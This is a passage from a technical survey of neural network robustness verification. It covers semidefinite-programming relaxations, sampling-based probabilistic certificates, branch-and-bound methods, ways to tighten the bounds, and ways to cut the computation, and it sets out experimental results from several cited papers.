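A Gaussian vector with 784 entries typically lies about 28 standard deviations from its mean, because the small deviations in its entries add up. The ellipsoid must extend that far in every direction, including the one that leads to the decision boundary, where the noise rarely exceeds two or three standard deviations.

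Fazlyab and colleagues ran only one small experiment, using networks with 2 inputs, one hidden layer of 10, 30 or 50 neurons, 2 outputs and random weights. The input was Gaussian, and they plotted the 95% output ellipsoid with 10,000 sampled outputs. For deeper networks, they can pass an ellipsoid from layer to layer if no layer is wider than the one before and the weight matrices have full rank. Otherwise all the layers have to go into one matrix inequality, as their *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (2019) describes.

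Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, later tested the semidefinite method on 30 random networks with 5 inputs and two hidden layers of 10 neurons. The task was to prove that each network gave the right answer with a probability of at least 95% under Gaussian noise. According to *SAVER* (2024), a toolbox that estimates such probabilities from samples, 24 of the networks met this threshold, but the semidefinite method proved it for none of them. On larger networks it ran out of memory or time. Wang and Tsiotras were testing a competitor to their own method, but the result is plausible because the ellipsoid and the relaxation each loosen the bound.

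### Certifying the region where a class lives

The ellipsoid method works much better if a region contains every possible input of a class. The outside probability is then zero, so a certificate for the region proves that the classifier never fails on that class. Soletskyi and Dalrymple (2024), in *Training Safe Neural Networks with Global SDP Bounds*, set up such a case using a synthetic dataset called Adversarial Spheres. Its inputs lie on two concentric spheres in d dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and each sphere is a class. Earlier work on this dataset found that very accurate classifiers still misclassify points that are easy to find.

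The network has one output f, which is negative for the inner class and positive for the outer one, so f is the margin for an inner point. The safety requirement is that f is at most zero everywhere in the ball of radius 1. This gives perfect recall, meaning that the network correctly classifies every point of the inner sphere, including unsampled points.

Training first and verifying afterwards did not work. PGD could find points inside the ball where an ordinarily trained network gave a positive output. When a network did become both accurate and safe, its weights had grown so large that no relaxation could prove it. Soletskyi and Dalrymple therefore made the semidefinite bound a constraint on training. They used ADMM (the alternating direction method of multipliers), which updates one group of unknowns at a time and penalises any disagreement between the groups:

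1. Update the dual multipliers by solving a system of linear equations.
2. Compute the matrix that has to be positive semidefinite and set its negative eigenvalues to zero.
3. Repeat the first two steps until the multipliers and the corrected matrix agree to within a tolerance.
4. Take one gradient step on the network's weights, which lowers the classification loss and pushes the bound towards zero or below. Then start again with the new weights.

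The tolerance turned out to be the critical setting. If it was too large, the bound lost contact with the true optimum and the trained network was unsafe. If it was too small, the algorithm spent its time on the multipliers and hardly changed the weights. The bound during training was imprecise in any case, so they computed it again at the end with a standard solver. (The eigenvalue repair described earlier would turn the solver's output into a rigorous bound.)

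All the networks had two hidden layers, each with three times as many neurons as there were inputs. The table gives results for four sizes, with all times measured on one Apple M2 Pro chip:

| Inputs | Hidden neurons | Accuracy | Training | SDP verification | α,β-CROWN verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 91.8% | 35 s | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |
| 10 | 60 | 96.9% | 48 s | 2.4 s | 7,484 s |
| 20 | 120 | 93.0% | 206 s | 10.4 s | timed out |
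| 40 | 240 | 91.8% | 1,209 s | 163 s | timed out |

The last column shows results for a leading verifier that combines bound propagation with branching (splitting the problem into cases). It finished quickly on the smallest network and timed out on every network with more than 10 inputs. Researchers usually test such verifiers on small balls around images, where linear bounds are fairly accurate. A ball that contains a whole class is much larger, and the number of cases grows exponentially with the dimension.

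Soletskyi and Dalrymple also explain this theoretically, by extending a result for random weights by Raghunathan and colleagues. On an ℓ2 ball of fixed radius, the semidefinite bound for a random network stays below a constant as the number of inputs d grows. They prove that linear bounds grow in proportion to d, even with one hidden layer. Their proof overstates the difference on the ℓ2 ball because it uses the box that encloses the ball. With ranges computed from the ball itself, linear bounds grow only like √d, which is still faster than the semidefinite bound.

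The largest network tested had 40 inputs, and accuracy did not decline up to that size. Verification time increased 16-fold from 20 to 40 inputs. If each further doubling had the same effect, verifying a network with 784 inputs would take about nine months. The training times exclude the search for good settings.

The shape of the region was a more serious obstacle. With cubes instead of spheres, the safe networks' accuracy fell from 98.6% with 2 inputs to 61.7% with 5. Guessing would give 50%. Soletskyi and Dalrymple suspect that the semidefinite bound becomes too loose to guide training, because its gap grows with dimension on the ℓ∞ ball but hardly grows on the ℓ2 ball.

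The method also can't certify the outer class. A convex relaxation that covers the outer sphere also covers the inner sphere inside it, so requiring a positive output throughout that region would make the network misclassify the whole inner class. All the errors therefore fall on the outer class. Since each class makes up half the data, an accuracy of 91.8% means that the network misclassifies about 16% of outer points, a figure that only sampling provides. Real classes are harder still, because nobody can draw a convex region that contains every handwritten 3 and no 8. The method is intended for control, where the safe states of a machine may well form such a region and problems are often small. The largest system in one earlier study that the paper cites was a six-dimensional quadrotor.

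### Sampling with a stated confidence

If a small probability of error is acceptable, random sampling does the same job with far less effort. Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, draw N noisy copies of an image and record the largest margin among them. If it is negative, the probability that noise causes a failure is at most t, with confidence 1 − δ, provided that

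N ≥ (2/t)(ln(1/δ) + 1).

For t = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this is about 25,000 samples. The Clopper-Pearson limit for zero failures gives the same guarantee with about 11,500 samples. The required number does not depend on the network's size, and the noise can have any distribution that a computer can sample from.

They applied this to MNIST networks with uniform noise and searched for the largest noise level at which the bound of 0.001 still held. They compared their method with PROVEN, a 2019 method that bounds the margin above and below by linear functions of the input, then bounds the probability that the upper function is positive. On a network with four layers of 1,024 ReLUs, PROVEN certified noise of up to 0.013 per pixel. Sampling certified 0.57, more than half the range from black to white, and took about nine minutes on a laptop.

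Anderson and Sojoudi attribute PROVEN's smaller certified noise levels to its linear bounds, which come from worst-case verification and loosen with depth. Their second experiment supports this explanation. On linear classifiers, where the linear step is exact, the sampling method certified noise levels only about 1.6 times as large as PROVEN's. However, PROVEN's bound is certain, while the sampling bound has a small chance of being wrong.

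The search for the best noise level increases that chance, because it draws new samples at every step and each step can go wrong with probability δ. The experiment also considered one randomly chosen wrong class per image. Bounding the probability of misclassification into any class requires checking all nine margins on each sample, which adds almost no computation.

Sampling can also replace the output ellipsoid. *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise* (2020) uses sampling to find where a network's random output lies, again with a guarantee that holds with high probability.

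### Certain bounds without semidefinite programming

*Probabilistic Verification of ReLU Neural Networks via Characteristic Functions* (2022) computes the distribution of a network's output using characteristic functions. A characteristic function encodes a distribution, and it simplifies sums because the characteristic function of a sum of independent variables is the product of their characteristic functions. According to Wang and Tsiotras, the method assumes that the neurons in each layer are independent, and it is impractical for deep and wide networks. The assumption usually fails because neurons in the same layer share their inputs, and the computed probability is then an approximation with no guarantee.

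*Make Sure You're Unsure* (2021) generalises the dual bound by replacing each numerical multiplier with a function of a layer's activations, which can account for the activations' distribution. Any choice of functions gives a valid bound. The best choice gives the exact answer, but finding it is as hard as solving the original problem. The quadratic in the moment method plays a role similar to that of these functions.

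Branch and bound divides the inputs into cases and bounds the probability of each. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, start with a box that contains all the inputs. If bound propagation proves that every input in a box is safe, or that every input fails, they add the box's probability to the safe or failing total. Otherwise they cut the box into smaller ones and try again. The failure probability is always guaranteed to lie between the failing total and that total plus the probability of the undecided boxes. On a problem from aircraft collision avoidance, their program, PV, took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier program.

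The general problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a 3-SAT formula. In practice, splitting the input space works well with a few input variables but poorly with hundreds.

Wang and Tsiotras split on the neurons instead. Each split assumes that one ReLU is on in one case and off in the other. Once every unstable neuron has a fixed state, the network is linear and its failure probability needs no relaxation. For the two-neuron network with Gaussian inputs, there are four cases:

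| State of the ReLUs | Condition for failure | Probability of this state and a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Both on | 2x₁ ≥ 1 | 0.617% |
| Only the first on | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | 0.010% |
| Only the second on | x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1 | 0.010% |
| Both off | Never | 0 |

The total is 0.64%, the true value from the earlier table. The number of cases grows exponentially in larger networks, so the method, BaB-prob, first bounds each case with linear functions and stops splitting as soon as the totals are enough to answer the question.

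In their experiments, that question was whether noise around an image left the answer correct with a probability of at least 95%. The table gives the share of problems that each method settled within two minutes. For BaB-prob it uses the version that splits the earliest layers first:

| Network | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |
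| MNIST, 2 layers of 256 | 784 | 70% | 33% | 100% |
| MNIST, 10 layers of 1,024 | 784 | 7% | 7% | 57% |

In theory, BaB-prob always terminates, and its answers are certain. In the experiments they are not quite certain, because computing the probability of each case exactly takes too long with hundreds of inputs, so the program estimates it by sampling. Wang and Tsiotras report a confidence above 99.99% for nearly all problems. They also cut off the Gaussian noise outside a ball that contains 99.7% of it, so a proven probability of 95% under the truncated noise guarantees only 94.7% under the full distribution.

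## Why the bound is loose and how to tighten it

The interval for the failure rate is wide when the attack finds no failure on many images that the relaxation also can't certify as robust, either because the attack is too weak or because the relaxation is too loose.

### Telling a weak attack from a loose relaxation

Running a stronger attack is the test that takes the least compute. PGD can take more steps, start from many random points and target each wrong class separately. Each success moves an image from open to failed and raises the lower bound on the failure rate, but an image stays open if every attack on it fails.

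Exact verification can determine whether each open image is vulnerable, and a small random sample is enough to learn whether the relaxation accounts for most of the gap. Suppose 90 images are open, and a complete verifier proves that 20 of them, picked at random, are all safe. With 95% confidence, at most about 14% of the open images are then vulnerable, so most of the gap comes from the relaxation. Images on which the verifier is slow have to stay in the sample, because they may be the vulnerable ones.

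The rank of the SDP's optimal matrix P provides a third test. If P has rank one, it describes a real input, whose pixels are in the row for the constant 1. On an open image the bound is positive, so the network misclassifies this input and PGD missed it. If P has a higher rank, it usually doesn't correspond to any real input, and the bound is probably loose.

Numerical solutions never have eigenvalues of exactly zero, so the test needs a threshold. Zhang counts P as rank one if its largest eigenvalue is more than 1,000 times the second largest. For the two-neuron network at ε = 0.4, the eigenvalues of the optimal P are 1.63, 0.24 and three zeros, so the ratio is only about 7.

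The bound can be tight even when P has a high rank. When several inputs share the worst margin, any mixture of their matrices is also optimal, and an interior-point solver converges to a solution of the highest possible rank. Running the network on the input in P's first row is therefore worthwhile whatever the rank. In the two-neuron example that input is (ε, 0), where z₁ + z₂ reaches its true maximum of 2ε, even though the bound is 2.41ε. Zhang reports a similar case for a network with 50 hidden neurons, where inputs taken from loose solutions still caused misclassification.

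P also shows which inputs make the bound loose. For each input xⱼ, the difference P[xⱼ²] − P[xⱼ]² is the squared sideways length of the input's vector, which is zero when P has rank one. In the two-neuron example, the difference is 0 for x₁ and ε² for x₂. *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2021) adds up these differences to measure how far P is from rank one.

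Limiting the rank of P makes the computation faster but does not by itself give a better certificate. *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (Chiu and Zhang, 2023) studies a family of programs that limit the rank of P to r. With r = 1 the program is the exact problem, and with the largest r it is the ordinary SDP. But all of these programs have the same dual, so the dual bound is never better than the SDP's.

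### When one hidden layer is exact

Zhang determines when P has rank one for a problem related to certification. The activation program fixes the perturbation set and maximises the margin. Zhang instead fixes a target for the last hidden layer and looks for the smallest Euclidean change to the input that brings the activations within a distance r of that target. The usual attack problem is a limiting case because, as r grows and the target moves away with it, the ball around the target flattens into the half-space where the wrong class outscores the correct one.

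With a single neuron, the task is to find the x nearest to the clean input x̄ for which max(0, x) is within r of a target t. Suppose that r is smaller than t and that x̄ lies below t − r. The true answer is then x = t − r. The relaxation turns x and z into vectors, with e pointing straight up, and the problem becomes geometric:

1. For a given x, the vector z lies in a cap of the ball whose diameter runs from the origin to x. If the point te is above that ball, its distance from the ball is ‖te − x/2‖ − ½‖x‖.
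2. This distance may be at most r, so ‖x − 2te‖ − ‖x‖ ≤ 2r. The points where the two sides are equal form one branch of a hyperbola with its foci at the origin and at 2te.
3. The branch is a dome around the origin, with its top at height t − r. The clean input lies inside the dome on its axis, and the relaxation projects it onto the nearest point of the dome.

The top of the dome is the true answer, and every other point on it leans to the side and corresponds to no real input. The top is the unique nearest point exactly when

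t − x̄ < t²/r.

The sides of the dome are closer to a point further down the axis. With x̄ = −1, t = 1 and r = 0.4, the condition holds and the relaxation correctly gives a distance of 1.6. With r = 0.8, the condition fails. The true distance is 1.2, but the relaxation returns a vector at height −0.28 with a sideways part of 0.75, which is only 1.04 away. This is still a sound lower bound on the perturbation an attacker needs, but it is loose.

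Zhang extends the argument to a whole hidden layer with weights W. Apart from the trivial case where the clean input already meets the target, the theorem has two conditions:

r < t_min / (2(1 + κ)) and ‖Wx̄ − t‖∞ < t_min² / (2rκ),

where t_min is the smallest target activation and κ = ‖W‖² ‖(WWᵀ)⁻¹‖∞. Zhang calls these assumptions mild, but they exclude a lot:

- Every target activation must be positive, so the theorem does not cover a target with even one ReLU off.
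- WWᵀ must have an inverse, which rules out layers with more neurons than inputs.
- Since κ is at least 1, r must be less than a quarter of the smallest target activation. The attack problem needs r to grow without limit.

The theorem does not show that the activation program is exact for one hidden layer. The program is not exact for the two-neuron network, where it gives a bound of 2.41ε and the true maximum is 2ε.

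The relaxation of the least-squares problem is exact more often than the theorem guarantees. Zhang took pairs of MNIST images, using one as the clean input and the other's activations as the target, and solved 1,000 cases for each setting. Real images normally switch some ReLUs off, which violates the first condition. Even so, the solution had rank one in every case with one layer of a convolutional network, though in none with two or more layers.

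Other exactness results concern the output over a fixed input set, which is closer to certification. One, by Chiu and colleagues, covers an ℓ2 ball centred at zero. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2025) gives conditions under which the method of Fazlyab and colleagues is exact for a single neuron, and for one layer whose input set is an ellipsoid or a box.

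### Why depth loosens the bound

Zhang uses the function ReLU(ReLU(x)) to explain why the relaxation fails for deeper networks. The second ReLU doesn't change the output, because its input is never negative, but it does change the relaxation. With one ReLU, the vector z has to lie in a ball around the target, and the shortest vector in that ball points straight up. With two, the vector for the first activation only has to lie outside a hyperbola, where tilted vectors can be about as short as the upright one.

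The activation program behaves the same way. Its bound for the ReLU whose input stays between −3ε and −ε was 0.125ε. Without intermediate bounds, adding a second ReLU raises the bound to 0.5ε and adding a third raises it to 0.65ε, although the real output is still 0.

The 0.5ε arises because the vector z₁ has height 0 and length ε, and the second ReLU turns half of that length into height. Each further layer can convert more of the length, so the bound approaches ε as layers are added.

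Intermediate bounds l and u prevent this by confining the activation's vector to a ball of diameter u − l, so its sideways part is at most (u − l)/2. Here interval arithmetic gives u = 0, so the bound is exactly 0 at every depth. This explains why Raghunathan and colleagues could certify so few images without these constraints.

### Better intermediate bounds

Halving a neuron's range halves how far its vector can lean, so tighter intermediate bounds improve the result without adding a single constraint.

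Chiu and Zhang measured how much intermediate bounds contribute. They tested three MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons on 1,000 images, with an ℓ2 ball as the perturbation set. One version of their program has no intermediate bounds. The other takes them from linear programs solved for each hidden neuron. The table gives the number of images that survived PGD and the number that each version certified, with the average time per image:

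| Training | Radius | Survived PGD | Without intermediate bounds | With intermediate bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 1.0 | 774 | 757 (28 s) | 762 (47 s) |
| Adversarial | 1.5 | 471 | 392 (20 s) | 411 (56 s) |
| Against the LP bound | 1.0 | 755 | 708 (29 s) | 730 (218 s) |
| Against the LP bound | 1.5 | 505 | 350 (23 s) | 391 (98 s) |
| Ordinary | 0.3 | 916 | 866 (21 s) | 911 (128 s) |
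| Ordinary | 0.7 | 485 | 187 (30 s) | 381 (156 s) |

Intermediate bounds help most where the first bound is loosest. On the ordinary network at radius 0.7, they doubled the number of certificates and took about five times as much computing time. On the adversarially trained network at radius 1.0, they added five certificates.

The version without intermediate bounds did much better here than in the 2018 experiment. This is probably because these networks have one fewer hidden layer and because an ℓ2 ball limits the combined length of all the input vectors, which leaves less sideways length to pass on.

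### The triangle constraint and products of constraints

The triangle constraint is the LP's upper line for each ReLU. In a semidefinite program it reads

P[z] ≤ u(P[y] − l)/(u − l)

for an unstable neuron whose input y lies between l and u. It also makes the program treat stable neurons exactly, so the 0.125ε above falls to 0. It gains nothing on the two-neuron network, where the line allows each output up to 1.5ε at the optimal P and the SDP already limits it to 1.21ε. The price is one more inequality per neuron and, in deep networks, more of the solver failures that Ueda and colleagues counted.

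Multiplying linear constraints together can exclude matrices that no single linear constraint excludes. If two linear expressions are never negative, their product is never negative either, and that product is linear in the entries of P. Adding the resulting inequalities to the relaxation is called the reformulation-linearization technique (RLT), and the inequalities are called RLT cuts.

For the two-neuron network, ε + x₂ and z₁ − y₁ are both non-negative at every real input. At the optimal P, their vectors are (ε, ε) and (0.207ε, −0.5ε), and the dot product is −0.293ε². So P violates the cut

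(ε + x₂)(z₁ − y₁) ≥ 0.

Adding this inequality and its mirror image, (ε − x₂)(z₂ − y₂) ≥ 0, lowers the bound from 2.41ε to 2.16ε, which removes about 60% of the excess over the true maximum.

A thousand linear inequalities have about half a million pairwise products, so practical programs include only some of them. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026) compares a program with triangle constraints but no RLT cuts to one that adds 10% of the cuts. On a network with layers of 100 neurons, both certified 41 of 96 images, but the cuts raised the average time per image from 559 to 3,699 seconds. With layers of 200 neurons, both certified 56 of 100, and the average time rose from 906 to 12,184 seconds.

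The paper nevertheless credits the cuts with improving the certification rate. Its own model, which handles all wrong classes in one program, certifies 71 images with 60% of the cuts on the larger network, but only 25 with all of them on the smaller one. Since that model differs in several other ways, neither result isolates the effect of the cuts. Cuts chosen in advance do not seem worth including, and it seems better to add the ones that the current P violates.

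### Splitting and nonconvex cuts

Splitting divides the perturbation set into parts and solves an SDP on each. The largest of the resulting bounds is valid for the whole set. Anderson and colleagues prove that this bound is never looser than the one without splitting. They also show that their measure of the distance from rank one is at most a quarter of the sum of the squared input ranges. Cutting one input's range into equal pieces minimises this limit for a given number of pieces.

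The choice of which input's range to halve can change the bound even when it doesn't change the limit. On the two-neuron network, halving either input's range lowers the limit from 2ε² to 1.25ε². Halving x₂'s range lowers the bound on z₁ + z₂ from 2.41ε to 2.19ε, but halving x₁'s range doesn't lower it, because the old optimal P is still admissible in one of the halves. The sideways lengths in P indicate which input to choose, since only x₂ has a nonzero sideways length.

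Anderson and colleagues report large gains on classifiers for the Iris data, which describe each flower by four measurements. The approach is much less promising for images, where halving the range of one pixel out of 784 lowers the limit by only 0.1%.

One can split on neurons instead, as BaB-prob does. Anderson and colleagues show that even the LP becomes exact for one hidden layer once every neuron is split, but splitting all n neurons requires solving 2ⁿ programs, and choosing the best few to split is NP-hard. Splitting on neurons helps with images because one neuron depends on many pixels, so a single split restricts all of them together.

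A nonconvex cut restores part of the missing rank condition inside a single program. A real input satisfies P[x₂²] ≤ P[x₂]², which is not a convex constraint. Disjunctive programming replaces it with a choice, such as "x₂ is at most zero or at least zero", and requires P to be a weighted average of one matrix for each case. The average's objective value cannot exceed the larger of the two matrices' values, so this choice gives the same 2.19ε as splitting x₂'s range, in one program about twice as large. Ma and Sojoudi (2020), in *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks*, add nonconvex cuts one after another and show, theoretically and experimentally, that the gap closes as more are added.

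These are the bounds that each remedy gives on the two-neuron network:

| Remedy | Programs to solve | Upper bound on z₁ + z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2.41ε |
| Triangle constraints | 1 | 2.41ε |
| Halve the range of x₁ | 2 | 2.41ε |
| Split on the first ReLU | 2 | 2.31ε |
| Halve the range of x₂ | 2 | 2.19ε |
| The two RLT cuts | 1 | 2.16ε |
| Split on both ReLUs | 4 | 2ε (exact) |

A good relaxation can also reduce the need for splitting. Chiu and Zhang gave the branching verifier α,β-CROWN up to 300 seconds per image. On the adversarially trained network at radius 1.0, it certified 672 images, 90 fewer than their semidefinite bound did without splitting. This comparison favours the SDP because per-neuron linear bounds are especially loose on the ℓ2 ball.

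### The completely positive program

Taking RLT cuts to their limit leads to a program with no gap. This program describes the network using only non-negative quantities, such as ε − x, ε + x, z and z − y, collected in a vector q. A matrix is completely positive if it is a sum of matrices qqᵀ in which every q has only non-negative entries. This is a stronger condition than being positive semidefinite, which allows the entries of q to have either sign.

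The program's maximum equals the true worst margin if we require the matrix to be completely positive and add the squares of the linear equations as constraints. The squared constraints ensure that every q in the sum satisfies the linear equations. The ReLU equation makes the average of z(z − y) zero, and no term in that average can be negative, so z(z − y) is zero for each q. Every q is then an actual input with its actual activations. The matrix is a mixture of these cases, so its margin cannot exceed the largest margin among them.

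The program is convex, but it is as hard as the original problem, since even deciding whether a given matrix is completely positive is NP-hard. A tractable substitute requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite with no negative entries, which amounts to adding every product of these quantities to the activation program as a cut. On the two-neuron network this still gives 2.16ε, and the remaining excess of 0.16ε comes from the weaker requirement.

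Higher-order sum-of-squares relaxations are larger semidefinite programs that also include products of more than two variables. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) shows that the second-order relaxation is exact for one-layer networks in which each ReLU shares inputs with at most one other. The two-neuron network meets this condition, but a dense layer, where every neuron takes every pixel as input, does not.

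### How training changes the tightness

As the 2018 networks showed, the LP works well only when training has left few neurons unstable, while the SDP tolerates many more.

Chiu and Zhang's results show the same difference on their three networks. The table gives the share of the images that survived PGD that each method certified. The SDP column uses intermediate bounds:

| Training | Radius | LP | α,β-CROWN | SDP |
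|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 1.0 | 27% | 87% | 98% |
| Adversarial | 1.5 | 2% | 53% | 87% |
| Against the LP bound | 1.0 | 54% | 85% | 97% |
| Against the LP bound | 1.5 | 5% | 63% | 77% |
| Ordinary | 0.3 | 79% | 87% | 99% |
| Ordinary | 0.7 | 8% | 26% | 79% |

At radius 1.0, training against the LP bound doubled the share the LP certified but hardly affected the share the SDP certified. At radius 1.5, the LP certified almost nothing regardless of training, because a larger ball makes more neurons unstable. The SDP's share also fell, but much more slowly.

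The SDP can still certify images on an ordinarily trained network, but the training limits the radius at which this is possible. At radius 0.7, PGD fooled the ordinary network on more than half of the images, so no method could certify them. Adversarial training therefore helps certification mainly by making more images robust. A developer who plans to certify with an SDP doesn't need to train against the LP bound, and doing so can reduce accuracy under attack. At radius 1.0, the network trained against the LP bound classified slightly fewer images correctly under PGD than the adversarially trained one.

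### An order for trying the remedies

1. Attack the open images again, starting from the input in P's first row. This takes seconds and may show that some of them need no better bound.
2. Tighten the intermediate bounds, first with bound propagation and then, for neurons that are still unstable, with two linear programs each. They make every later step more effective, because the triangle constraints, the RLT cuts and the choice of splits all depend on them.
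3. Add the triangle constraints. If the solver begins to fail on a deep network, take them out again for the images concerned.
4. Evaluate the RLT cuts at the current P, which requires only its entries, and add the most strongly violated ones. Solve again, and stop when the bound hardly moves.
5. Split only on images whose bound is already close to zero, and start with the inputs or neurons whose vectors lean most. Ten successive splits can mean 1,024 programs for each wrong class.
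6. Retrain if the weights are not yet final and many images are still open. All the certificates then have to be computed again.

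## Reducing the time and memory the bound takes

The activation program's matrix P has one row and one column for every input and every hidden neuron, plus one for the constant 1. A computer stores each entry in eight bytes. At each step, a solver factorises matrices of this size, which takes work roughly proportional to the cube of the number of rows. The table shows what this means for three networks, with the work measured relative to the four-layer MNIST network of 2018:

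| Network | Rows of P | Memory for one dense copy | Work per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer MNIST network | 1,135 | 10 MB | 1 |
| Network with 10,000 activations | about 10,000 | 0.8 GB | about 700 |
| Largest network in the SDP-CROWN experiments | 65,537 | 34 GB | about 190,000 |

In 2018, a solve on a network of the smallest size took about 25 minutes on a four-core processor. If the time grew only with the cube of the number of rows, a solve on the largest network would take about nine years. Each image requires a separate solve for every wrong class.

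A general-purpose interior-point solver can need even more time and memory. In the worst case it sets up a system of linear equations with one unknown for every distinct entry of P, so its memory grows with the fourth power of the number of neurons and its running time with the sixth. Dathathri and colleagues estimate that it would need about 10 petabytes of memory for a network with 10,000 activations.

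Some savings, such as skipping images that PGD has already broken, using bound propagation to rule out the easy wrong classes, and stopping as soon as the dual bound is negative, have no drawbacks. Larger savings require changing the semidefinite program or how it is solved, and most involve a tradeoff.

### Splitting P by layer

Each ReLU constraint relates a neuron only to the layer before it, so no constraint in the activation program contains the product of two activations two or more layers apart. The entries of P for those products matter only because the whole matrix has to be positive semidefinite.

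Chordal decomposition removes them by replacing P with a smaller matrix for each pair of consecutive layers. Each of these matrices must be positive semidefinite, and neighbouring matrices must agree on the layer they share.

Requiring only the smaller blocks to be positive semidefinite gives the same bound as the full program if one can always fill in the missing entries so that the whole matrix is positive semidefinite. For example, three variables in a chain might have ones on the diagonal, P₁₂ = P₂₃ = 0.8 and no value for P₁₃. Both 2 × 2 blocks are positive semidefinite, and setting P₁₃ = 0.64 makes the full 3 × 3 matrix positive semidefinite too.

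Filling in the missing entries can fail if the variables form a loop. Suppose four variables form a ring with P₁₂ = P₂₃ = P₃₄ = 1 and P₄₁ = −1. Each 2 × 2 block is still positive semidefinite. But if the full matrix were too, its entries would be inner products of four unit vectors. All four vectors would have to point the same way because of the three ones, and the fourth would have to point away from the first because of the −1, so no choice of the missing entries works.

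The missing entries can always be filled in when the graph of specified entries is chordal, meaning that every loop of four or more points has an edge between two points that aren't neighbours on the loop. *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) shows that the verification problem has this property. *Chordal and factor-width decompositions for scalable semidefinite and polynomial optimization* (2021) describes the layers as a chain in which each block covers two neighbouring layers. Fazlyab and colleagues' method for carrying ellipsoids through a network also splits in this way. *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification* (2022) gives a decomposition that is as expressive as the original program, then splits it again to reduce the computation further.

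The saving depends on the shape of the network. For the four-layer MNIST network, the blocks have 985, 301 and 151 rows. The work, which grows with the cube of the number of rows, falls by only a third because the 784 inputs account for most of the first block. With nine hidden layers of 100 neurons instead, the work falls to about a sixth.

Boyer and colleagues timed programs with and without the decomposition on two MNIST networks of this deeper kind. The 2018 program took about 12 times as long per image as the layered program on the network with 100-neuron layers, and about 54 times as long on the one with 200-neuron layers. The layered program also leaves out neurons that are always off, so the decomposition may not account for the whole difference.

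Splitting has two drawbacks, although neither loosens the original program. It adds equations to make the blocks agree, about 5,000 for a shared layer of 100 neurons. It also rules out RLT cuts that multiply activations from distant layers, because no block contains those products.

Very wide layers remain a problem. In the network with 65,537 rows, the two largest consecutive layers have 32,768 and 8,192 neurons, and their block alone takes 13 GB.

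### One program for all wrong classes

A separate program for each wrong class means up to 99 programs per image when there are a hundred classes. Boyer and colleagues combine them into one. They add an unknown βⱼ for each wrong class j, which is 1 for the class with the largest margin and 0 for the others. The objective is then

Σⱼ βⱼ · (margin of class j), with Σⱼ βⱼ = 1.

Its maximum is the largest margin of any wrong class, so a negative upper bound certifies the image against all of them.

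The objective multiplies the β's by activations of the last hidden layer, so the β's join the last block of P. Without further constraints, the relaxation would allow fractional β's, such as a half for each of two classes, with products that match no real case. The program therefore adds constraints. For example, the product of two different β's must be zero, and the range of each activation limits its product with each β. The program can leave out a wrong class if another wrong class scores at least as high throughout the perturbation set.

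The combined program also removes stable neurons, which are either always on or always off. It can delete a neuron that is always off without changing the network's output. A neuron that is always on equals its input, so the program can replace it with a linear expression in the previous layer's outputs.

This second replacement conflicts with the decomposition. Suppose a network computes z₁ = max(0, x + 2) and z₂ = max(0, z₁ − 2), and x stays between −1 and 1. Then z₁ is always on, so z₁ = x + 2 and z₂ = max(0, x). The ReLU equation for z₂ becomes z₂² = z₂x, but no block has an entry for z₂x because the two activations are two layers apart. Boyer and colleagues replace such a product with linear limits. Here z₂ ≥ 0 and −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, so the product lies between −z₂ and z₂. Replacing the equation with these inequalities makes the bound looser.

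In return, the blocks contain only the unstable neurons, except in the last hidden layer, where the always-on neurons stay because the objective uses them. In a separate test, removing the always-on neurons cut the combined program's running time by more than 60% when there were at least 1.5 times as many of them as unstable neurons. The bound also loosened less when more neurons were stable.

The experiments used two MNIST networks and one for CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes. All three networks had adversarial training. The table gives the number of correctly classified images that each method certified and its average time per image:

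| Network | Combined program | Layered program with 10% of RLT cuts | Layered program | 2018 program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, layers of 100, ε = 0.026 | 25 of 96 (5,896 s) | 41 of 96 (3,699 s) | 41 of 96 (559 s) | not reported (6,717 s) |
| MNIST, layers of 200, ε = 0.015 | 71 of 100 (5,054 s) | 56 of 100 (12,184 s) | 56 of 100 (906 s) | not reported (48,817 s) |
| CIFAR-100, ε = 0.001 | 121 of 139 (2,091 s) | not reported (92,776 s) | not reported (72,136 s) | solver failed |

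On the smaller MNIST network, the combined program certified 16 fewer images than the layered program and took about ten times as long. On the larger one, it certified 15 more and took five to six times as long. The paper concludes that the combined program offers the best trade-off between certification and time, but these results don't support that for classifiers with ten classes. It would be faster to run the layered program first and try the combined one only on the images left undecided.

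The case for the combined program is stronger at a hundred classes, although the older methods were each run on only one CIFAR-100 image. The layered program took 20 hours on that image. Boyer and colleagues say its running time grows exponentially with the number of classes, although the number of programs grows only in proportion to it. They also merged three image collections into one with 67 classes and timed the combined program and the older program with RLT cuts on 5, 20, 50 and 67 of them. The combined program's time stayed stable, while the older program's rose steeply.

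The experiment covered 1,000 images. The network classified only 139 of them correctly, and 121 of those (87%) were certified. The verified accuracy is therefore 12.1%, and the upper bound on the sample's failure rate is 87.9%, nearly all of it from ordinary misclassifications. For the MNIST networks, the combined program's bounds are 75% and 29%, compared with 59% and 44% for the layered program. The MNIST images come from the training set, so these figures don't estimate the failure rate on new images.

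### Solving the dual without storing a matrix

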